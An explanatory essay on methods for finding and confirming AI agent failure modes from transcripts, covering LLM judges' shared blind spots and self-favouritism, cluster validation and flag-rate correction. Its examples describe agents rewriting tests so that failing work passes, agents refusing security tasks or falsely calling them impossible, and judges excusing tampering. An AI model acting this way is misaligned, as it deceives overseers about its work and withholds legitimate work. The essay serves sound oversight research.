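Qualitative researchers disagree about whether an analyst's influence on the findings is a defect. Those who measure agreement between coders treat it as a bias to reduce. Braun and Clarke (2024), in *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine*, argue that the researcher inevitably shapes the result.

Researchers have to declare their assumptions and keep questioning them, a practice called reflexivity. Braun and Clarke object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it leaves out the people who developed the themes. They found very little discussion of reflexivity in the 20 medical papers they reviewed.

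In *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, a study of patients and health care providers in Jordan, one researcher led the coding and a second read six early transcripts. Where the two interpreted something differently, the lead researcher used the difference to reconsider assumptions and the boundaries between codes. The second reading was not meant to verify the codes, and the researchers did not calculate agreement.

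Both approaches are limited as ways to discover failures, because independent coders won't correct an expectation they all share, and declaring an expectation doesn't remove its effect. Still, declaring it helps readers check for that effect. For example, readers can compare the Gemini findings with the example labels only because the researchers published their prompt.

### Can a model be reflexive?

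Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* that generative AI does not fit reflexive analysis, because the method requires a human researcher who is subjective and has a position of their own. They wrote with the support of 419 researchers from 32 countries.

In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) argues that the title asks the wrong question and that researchers should study how a person and a model perform together. He criticises a test led by Jowsey in which Microsoft's Copilot analysed published sets of interviews. For one set, seven of the eight quotations in Copilot's analysis were invented. De Paoli blames the test's design, because the testers supplied all the interviews at once, asked for every phase of the analysis in one prompt, and made little effort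 to improve it. He recommends supplying the interviews in smaller pieces, running each phase separately, and making adjustments until the output is good enough.

This advice is practical, but it gives the analyst's expectations another way to influence the findings. The analyst has to decide when the output is good enough, and one who expects sycophancy may keep adjusting the prompt until the pipeline finds some.

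Others take positions between these two. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, favour using AI critically over rejecting it outright. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, proposes asking who has authority over the interpretation, and distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led practices. By that test, most clustering pipelines are AI-led until someone examines the finished clusters.

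A model can have a consistent slant even though it has no life history. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) accepts that models lack a researcher's positionality (the standpoint from which a person interprets) but warns that they may reflect cultural norms in their training data. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) goes further and applies positionality to language models, as a broader tool than bias for understanding them.

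A developer could ask a model to state its assumptions, but a plausible answer wouldn't show how the model reads transcripts. Changing the model or the prompt and seeing which categories disappear would be more informative. The developer can measure the model's expectations this way and state their own directly.

People also need to read material that the model has not filtered. In *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (2026), researchers read the raw data alongside the model's output at every phase. When people later coded data that no model had processed, they found several gaps in the categories. The researchers claim only that such practices let people inspect possible sources of bias, which seems a realistic goal for failure research too.

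### Blind spots that models share

A monitoring model's expectations are especially harmful when the model it monitors shares them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as their capability increases.

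Kim and colleagues used each model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Some judges especially overrated models from their own company. Similarly, a model that would tamper with a test may well summarise another agent's tampering as a routine repair.

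Lu and colleagues used the four models and three collections of agent runs from their repeatability test to check whether the codebooks depended more on the transcripts or on the model reading them. Codebooks that different models wrote about the same collection were more alike than codebooks about different collections, even those written by a single model. The result also held when compared with 1,000 random reshufflings of the collection labels.

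This is good evidence that the models did not simply write down what they already believed about agents. But the collections covered customer service, web browsing and software engineering, so some of the similarity could come from each subject's vocabulary. The test also can't detect a shared omission, because the codebooks would have agreed just as well if all four models had ignored, for example, exposed passwords.

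Lu and colleagues acknowledge that all four models were from OpenAI's GPT family, so they repeated the software-engineering analysis with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It met the stopping rule after a median of four batches and produced a median of 11 categories, while a GPT-5-mini codebook for the same collection had 20. Lu and colleagues did not match Gemini's categories to GPT-5-mini's, so the Gemini codebooks might cover the same failures in broader terms or might leave some out. They accept that testing one model on one collection can't establish that the method works across model families.

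### Do models favour their own family?

A judge model may favour an answer because it came from a related model, which is a different problem from sharing that model's blind spots. This favouritism is hard to measure because the related model's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four. Yi's judge appeared neutral, while Qwen's judge supported Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more than the others, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, every family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other judges.

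Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models favour their own or their family's answers when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight models ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no family favouritism in any of them. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a judge had no advantage when reading text by a model in its own family. Favouritism is therefore common but not universal, so a developer would have to measure it for the particular judge and task.

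Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when the same action appeared in a new conversation. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code written after it had followed malicious instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference on its own. The bias would affect a developer who asks agents to list their own mistakes at the end of a run and then clusters the lists. A pipeline that gives finished transcripts to a model in a new conversation should avoid it.

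### Which remedies help

An audit trail lets people check how a category came about. For example, Lu and colleagues' system kept a record, without which readers would not know that it had merged speculative edits into a broader category. The trail contains only what the model coded, though, so an audit can reveal a doubtful interpretation but not a step the model ignored. To find such omissions, someone also has to read whole transcripts, preferably before seeing the codebook.

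Searching for counterexamples is more demanding because it can prove the analyst wrong. An analyst who reads only failed web-browsing runs will see many agents click the most visible button and may conclude that this causes failure. Lu and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones and found that clicking a visible button was linked to success on its own, but to failure when the agent then declared the task complete without checking. The method still depends on who labels the cases, and here GPT-5-mini both wrote the codebook and applied it, so it could have missed the same counterexamples both times. The search also begins only after someone has proposed a pattern.

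Blinding prevents readers from being influenced by what they are supposed to find. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the people who checked the labels did not know which model had produced a conversation, how it had scored or what the automated judge had decided. A developer could do the same for a cluster by mixing its transcripts with similar ones from outside it and not telling readers the cluster's name.

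Hiding a transcript's origin is less effective when the reader is a model. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge model's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per token, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the judge's estimated favouritism towards its own family by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the favouritism, but if it does, removing model names from transcripts will not help much, because the familiar style remains.

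Using several model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error on true-or-false claims:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models each miss 30% of test tampering. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 9% of cases. In one of the experiments, which used answers read from the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. With those values, two models from the same family would jointly miss 16.6% of cases, and two from different families would jointly miss 14.5%. If each model missed only 20%, two from the same family would jointly miss 9.8%, so using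 more accurate models would help more than using models from different families.

Pairing models from different families made little difference to the share of false claims that both accepted. The share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading judges carries only about two votes' worth of independent information. These tests used short factual claims, so the numbers may differ for transcripts. A model from a second family is still worth adding if the analyst reads every category that only one model proposed, but agreement between the two models is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

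Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require known answers. A model judges a claim and its opposite separately, and if it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. For a transcript, the claims could be "the agent tampered with the test" and "the agent did not tamper with the test". The check detects contradictions, so it would miss a consistent error. A model that treats tampering as routine would reject the first claim, accept the second and pass.

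Finally, researchers can fix their prompts and rules in advance. Awuni and colleagues divided their 200 test prompts into exploratory and confirmatory sets before the analysis. They also excluded the model Falcon 40B because it declared a tie in 88.5% of comparisons. They had set the exclusion criteria before calculating any family preference, so readers have less reason to suspect that they dropped an inconvenient result. A developer could likewise record in advance the sample, the facet question, the example labels, the number of clusters and the rule for choosing which clusters to read. This would prevent the developer from running many versions and reporting only the one that matched expectations.

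A fixed prompt can still be slanted, and the same slant will then affect every run, so it would be better to use several fixed prompts. One could include examples from AI safety, another unrelated examples, and a third no examples. If a sycophancy cluster appeared only under the first prompt, the developer should suspect the examples. One of Lu and colleagues' reworded prompts changed the worked examples, but they compared whole codebooks instead of individual categories. Developers can still improve prompts by trial and error, as De Paoli recommends, as long as they do so on one set of transcripts and apply the final versions unchanged to another.

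## How to confirm that a cluster is a failure mode

A named cluster is a hypothesis about how a model behaves. Lu and colleagues want people to review the paper's categories before anyone treats them as facts about agents. Cluster 212, for example, suggests that agents rewrite tests so that they pass. A developer has to go back to the transcripts to find out whether agents do this, how often, and why.

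Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the worry is that an agent might delete a database, a few confirmed incidents are enough, and people can easily discard the false alarms. The five database uploads would not need statistics either, because anyone who opened the transcripts would see the public links. Estimating how common a failure is requires measured error rates, and establishing its cause requires an experiment.

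Sometimes opening one file is enough to confirm a failure. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search many of the transcripts for problems. The search led them to a file of worked examples that came with one agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The file contained actual test questions, so they threw out that agent's results, which had cost about $1,000 to produce.

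### Reading members and near-misses

The most detailed published procedure is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluator METR and others. It advises analysts to define their purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and only then use the results. A scanner is any automated check for a pattern, from a keyword search to an LLM judge. The guide's examples use Inspect Scout, a free tool that can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

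In the guide's main example, agents did worse than expected on a set of security puzzles. The researchers read some low-scoring runs and saw agents decline important steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed those that agents had worded differently. The researchers knew to look for refusals only because they had read some runs first, and they would have undercounted them if they had not checked the keyword results.

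For cluster 212, a developer might open 40 random members and read the full transcripts instead of the summaries. About ten would show tampering and 30 would show legitimate edits. The developer also needs near-misses, which are transcripts outside the cluster that might show the same behaviour. The developer can start with the summaries closest to the cluster, but these won't include tampering that the pipeline filed under billing or dates. A simple program could list every run that changed a test file, regardless of its summary.

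Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading runs of different lengths and outcomes, including successes that took suspiciously few steps. The successes matter here because a run with a falsified test usually counts as one.

False alarms do little harm at this stage. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that might, for example, flag every internet search, and then narrowing the criteria after people have read the flagged transcripts.

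### A definition that can exclude cases

"Handles tests poorly" could describe almost any run in the cluster, so no transcript could count against it. A useful definition has conditions that a reader can find unmet. For test tampering, they might be:

1. The agent changed a test or its expected result.
2. The change made a failing test pass.
3. Nothing in the task or the program's documentation showed that the old test was wrong.
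4. The user had not asked for the change.

The billing run meets all four conditions, while each of the 300 legitimate edits in cluster 212 fails the third or fourth. Whether the agent admitted what it did should be a separate label, because an agent can tamper openly.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a definition of this kind for customer-service agents that give in to persuasion. A run counts only if a written policy forbids what the user wants, the user presses for it anyway, and the agent then grants it. A run in which the agent breaks the policy by mistake, without pressure from the user, doesn't count.

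The way a category is defined can make it look linked to failure. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues counted "environmental barriers", such as browser crashes, only in runs that ended without a final answer. Such runs can hardly succeed, so the definition itself could produce a large gap like the one they found, with barriers in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. By contrast, tool errors on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, appeared in 97.7% of failed runs and in every successful one, so they are real but don't help explain which runs fail.

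### Why the data that produced a cluster can't confirm it

Suppose a developer gives each of 200 transcripts a random number from a single bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the numbers contain no real groups. K-means with k = 2 will still split them near 0, into halves that average about −0.8 and 0.8. A standard t-test comparing those averages would give a t value of about 19 and a p-value far below one in a billion. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same, but the test assumes that someone chose the groups without looking at the numbers, and k-means used the numbers to choose them.

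In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 two-dimensional points drawn from the same distribution. They used an algorithm to split each dataset into three clusters, then tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. The standard test reported significant differences far more often than it should have. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) found the same problem with k-means, the algorithm that Clio uses.

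New data don't necessarily help. If the developer draws 200 more random numbers and assigns each to the nearer of the two old centres, the new groups will again average about −0.8 and 0.8, because the developer is still using one measurement both to form the groups and to compare them. Both teams showed that splitting a dataset in half fails for this reason.

Both teams also worked out a corrected test, which considers only those datasets for which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters. The test assumes normally distributed data, which may not describe embeddings well. Even a valid result would show only that two clusters have different average embeddings.

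Transcript analysts can easily make the same mistake when they describe a cluster in words. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, describe the common practice of validating clusters by testing whether a feature differs between them. If a developer reports that summaries in cluster 212 mention tests unusually often, that doesn't confirm a failure mode, because the summaries were grouped by that shared vocabulary. A better check uses new transcripts and a measurement that wasn't used in the clustering, such as a person's judgement after reading the whole run.

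Testing clusters on new transcripts also protects against coincidental findings. If a developer checks 1,000 meaningless clusters for a link with failed runs, about 50 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Only two or three of those 50 would pass again on new transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues' main result shows how selection can complicate a real finding. They judged 25 of the 50 airline tasks in TAU-bench to be flawed. Removing these tasks raised the average share that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. But the researchers had used very low success rates as a clue when they developed their criteria, and they applied the criteria only to failed runs. Removing tasks that agents fail would raise the score even if the tasks were hard but not flawed. The specific errors they found, such as a date of birth in the answer key that didn't match the one in the database,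 are better evidence of flawed tasks.

### Labelling by hand and measuring the judge

Once the definition is fixed, at least two people should apply it to new transcripts without seeing the cluster names or the judge's answers, and report how well they agreed before discussing their differences. The sample has to include transcripts that the judge did not flag, or nobody can tell what it missed. Kirgis and colleagues add that the sample should exclude transcripts the team used to refine the definition.

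Several teams have published checks of this kind. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, which uses a language model to search for transcripts that match a written description. In the table, "instruction violation" means the agent broke an explicit instruction in the task, and "verification" means it checked its own work.

| Study | What the judge looked for | Cases checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
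| Kapoor and colleagues | Instruction violations, AssistantBench | 49 | 0.87 | Not measured |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Verification, CORE-Bench | 31 | 1.00 | Not measured |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Instruction violations, TAU-bench | 36 | 0.94 | Not measured |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Flawed tasks, GPT-5 as judge | 50 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Flawed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 50 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

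Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision because checking a flag in a long transcript is much easier than searching for something the judge missed. Their results are good evidence that most flags were right, but they don't show how many cases the judge missed. A judge that correctly flagged 31 runs and missed another 279 would also have a precision of 1.00, with a recall of 10%. Even 31 correct flags out of 31 are compatible with a true precision as low as 91%. (The paper's text names SciCode as the third benchmark, while its table lists TAU-bench.)

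The recall figures from Kirgis and colleagues may be somewhat too high. The researchers checked the tasks by hand after the judges had produced an initial set, so the judges' answers could have influenced theirs. The correct labels are also open to dispute. A team at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks, and the two teams agreed on 41. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms could therefore be real flaws that Kirgis and colleagues did not accept.

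Dubois and colleagues report a much higher score for their refusal scanner, an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 on 400 hand-labelled runs. However, refusals are relatively easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied all the labels. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner model, so it's unclear which one produced the score. The scanner's errors led the researchers to widen their definition of indirect refusal to include agents abandoning a task by claiming that it was impossible. They then tested the revised scanner on the same 400 runs, although a new set would have been a fairer test.

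CAISI found that its reviewer models became more reliable when given the intended solution to each task and examples of what should and should not count. It also runs several models and looks at the cases where they disagree, which often reveal an unclear rule. A developer who replaces the judge model has to repeat the validation, because a new model may apply the same definition differently.

### From flags to a rate

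Suppose the judge then reads 10,000 new coding runs and flags 3% of them for test tampering. Hand labels have shown that its sensitivity, another name for recall, is 0.80. Its specificity is 0.98, so it correctly leaves 98% of the other runs unflagged. The flags therefore come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

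true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this case, the true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%, so about 128 of the 10,000 runs involve tampering. The judge flags about 103 of them and misses about 25. It also flags about 197 of the 9,872 runs without tampering, so only about a third of its 300 flags are correct.

The same judge would have much higher precision on a validation set in which half the runs involved tampering: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.02), or 98%. Analysts often build balanced sets like this because a random sample would contain few positive cases, but the precision they measure won't apply to ordinary traffic.

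Sensitivity and specificity are also only estimates. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 known cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 0.56 and 0.94, which would imply a rate of tampering from 1.1% to 1.9%. Errors in specificity matter even more when a behaviour is rare. The estimated rate would be 2.5% if specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, and zero if it were 0.97, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag.

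Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. With θ for the estimated true rate, p for the flag rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

n is the number of runs the judge scanned, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labelled runs without and with the behaviour. When θ is small, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is close to 1, so most of the variance comes from error in the specificity estimate. With 200 labelled runs without tampering and 20 with it, specificity contributes about 96% of the variance, and the 95% interval is zero to 3.8%. Labelling 2,000 runs without tampering instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 0.3% and 2.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling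 a small pilot set first, then using the results to decide which kind of run to label more of.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, the estimate is unstable and its interval can widen sharply. The same 3% flag rate would imply that 5.6% of runs involve tampering if sensitivity were 0.20, and 33% if it were 0.05.

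*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle transactions, using a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known problems. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so its flag rate could not be corrected for the problems it missed. The paper calculates that a 10% flag rate from such a judge would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. It gives this range only as a rough illustration, partly because it measured recall for types of problem, not for individual turns.

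The correction itself can also produce a zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and measured the judge's specificity at 0.968, which means a false alarm rate of 3.2%. Its method sets the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate is below the false alarm rate. A developer using that rule and that judge would get an estimate of zero from a 3% flag rate, but this would mean only that false alarms could explain all the flags.

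All these calculations assume that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled runs. That is doubtful if the known cases all came from cluster 212, since a language model had described them in a way that made them easy to group. The judge may do worse on the 150 cases that the pipeline scattered elsewhere.

Reading a random sample of unflagged runs avoids this problem. Suppose people read all 300 flagged runs and find 103 real cases, then read 1,000 of the 9,700 unflagged runs and find three more. Scaled to all 9,700, that gives about 29 missed cases, for a total of 132, or 1.3% of the 10,000 runs. The 95% interval for the missed cases is roughly 6 to 85, so the overall rate is between 1.1% and 1.9%. This method takes more reading than a small labelled set does, but it doesn't depend on how the judge performs on other data.

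### Predicting failure and causing it

A behaviour can be common among failed runs without causing them to fail. Lu and colleagues recorded whether each category in their codebook was present in each run, and whether certain pairs of categories occurred together. They then fitted a regression on these features, with failure coded as 1 and success as 0, so a positive coefficient means a feature is associated with failure when the other features are held constant.

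In the software-engineering runs, using a sweeping workaround had a coefficient of +4.10, while building a small program to reproduce the bug had a coefficient of −1.82. If the model was logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the odds of failure were about 60 times higher with the workaround. In the web-browsing runs, clicking a visible control had a coefficient of −2.59, but clicking a visible control and then finishing without verification had a coefficient of +3.28.

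Runs with a workaround can fail more often even if workarounds don't cause failures, because hard tasks can lead to both. Suppose agents use a workaround in 10 of 100 runs on easy tasks and 60 of 100 runs on hard tasks. Whether or not they use one, they fail 20% of the time on easy tasks and 80% of the time on hard tasks. Overall, 50 of the 70 runs with a workaround fail (71%), compared with 50 of the 130 without one (38%), but banning workarounds would not prevent any of these failures.

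Some behaviours are also consequences of a failure already under way. For example, Lu and colleagues linked failure in customer service to finding a payment error late and handing the case to a person (coefficient +1.64). The handover may well have been the right response by then.

The regression also fit one set of runs much better than another. Nagelkerke's R², which measures fit from 0 to 1, was 0.618 for a set of 170 customer-service runs but only 0.106 for a set of 792. The two models used a similar number of features, so the first had probably fitted some of the noise in its small sample.

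Lu and colleagues also tried to predict failure from the first half of each run. This excludes behaviour that appears only at the end, but a good prediction doesn't identify a cause. In customer service, sorting the half-finished runs into ten k-means clusters predicted failure better than GPT-5-mini's codebook did, scoring 0.687 against 0.624 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clusters may have done better because they separated easy requests from hard ones, which would help a developer decide which runs to watch but not what to change.

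Kirgis and colleagues recommend adjusting for the task and the model, and even then avoiding causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Kapoor and colleagues describe such an experiment, in which a developer would save the state of the agent and its environment at the point of failure, correct the error, and run the agent again from there. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford to do this, so they don't know whether fixing the errors they found would have led to success or only to the next error.

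For the billing run, the developer could restore the state just before step 41, where the agent rewrote the test, and replay it 50 times unchanged. If the developer suspects that the series of failed repairs led to the rewrite, they could run another 50 replays with those repairs removed from the history. Suppose the agent tampers with the test in 30 of the first 50 replays and eight of the second. The difference is 44 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 27 to 61, which is strong evidence that the failed repairs contributed. A third set of replays, with an unrelated passage of similar length removed, would check whether shortening the history has the same effect by itself.

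These replays would explain only the billing run, so the developer should repeat them for other confirmed cases. If the tampering stops in some runs when the failed repairs are removed, and in others only when the user no longer insists on a passing test, the category contains at least two failure modes. Making the test files read-only would prevent both and might be an excellent fix, but it wouldn't reveal why the agents had tampered with them.

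### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough information to repeat the calculations and see where the finding could be wrong. The example below uses the invented figures for test tampering.

| Item | What the report would give |
|---|---|
| Discovery sample | 100,000 runs, with their dates, sources and filters |
| Pipeline | The summary question and any example labels, the models, the number of clusters and the number of repeat runs |
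| Selection | How many clusters people opened, and how many they rejected |
| Definition | The four conditions, with borderline cases that count and ones that don't |
| Confirmation sample | 10,000 later coding runs that played no part in discovery |
| Human labels | Who read the runs, what they knew beforehand, and how far they agreed |
| Judge | Model version and full prompt; 103 of 300 flags correct; three cases in 1,000 unflagged runs |
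| Rate | 3% flagged; an estimated 1.3% real, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 1.9% |
| Cause | 30 of 50 replays without the change and eight of 50 with it, or a statement that nobody tested the cause |

Counts are more useful than percentages alone because they let readers find mistakes and calculate their own confidence intervals. The number of rejected clusters is also useful, because one confirmed failure mode out of five clusters is a very different result from one out of 1,000, even if the evidence for that one is equally good.

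Readers should also be able to see the transcripts where possible. When privacy or trade secrets are a concern, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details or limiting access to independent evaluators. CAISI recommends that evaluators who can't share transcripts at least publish their settings and review methods. It cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let outsiders work out how a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.
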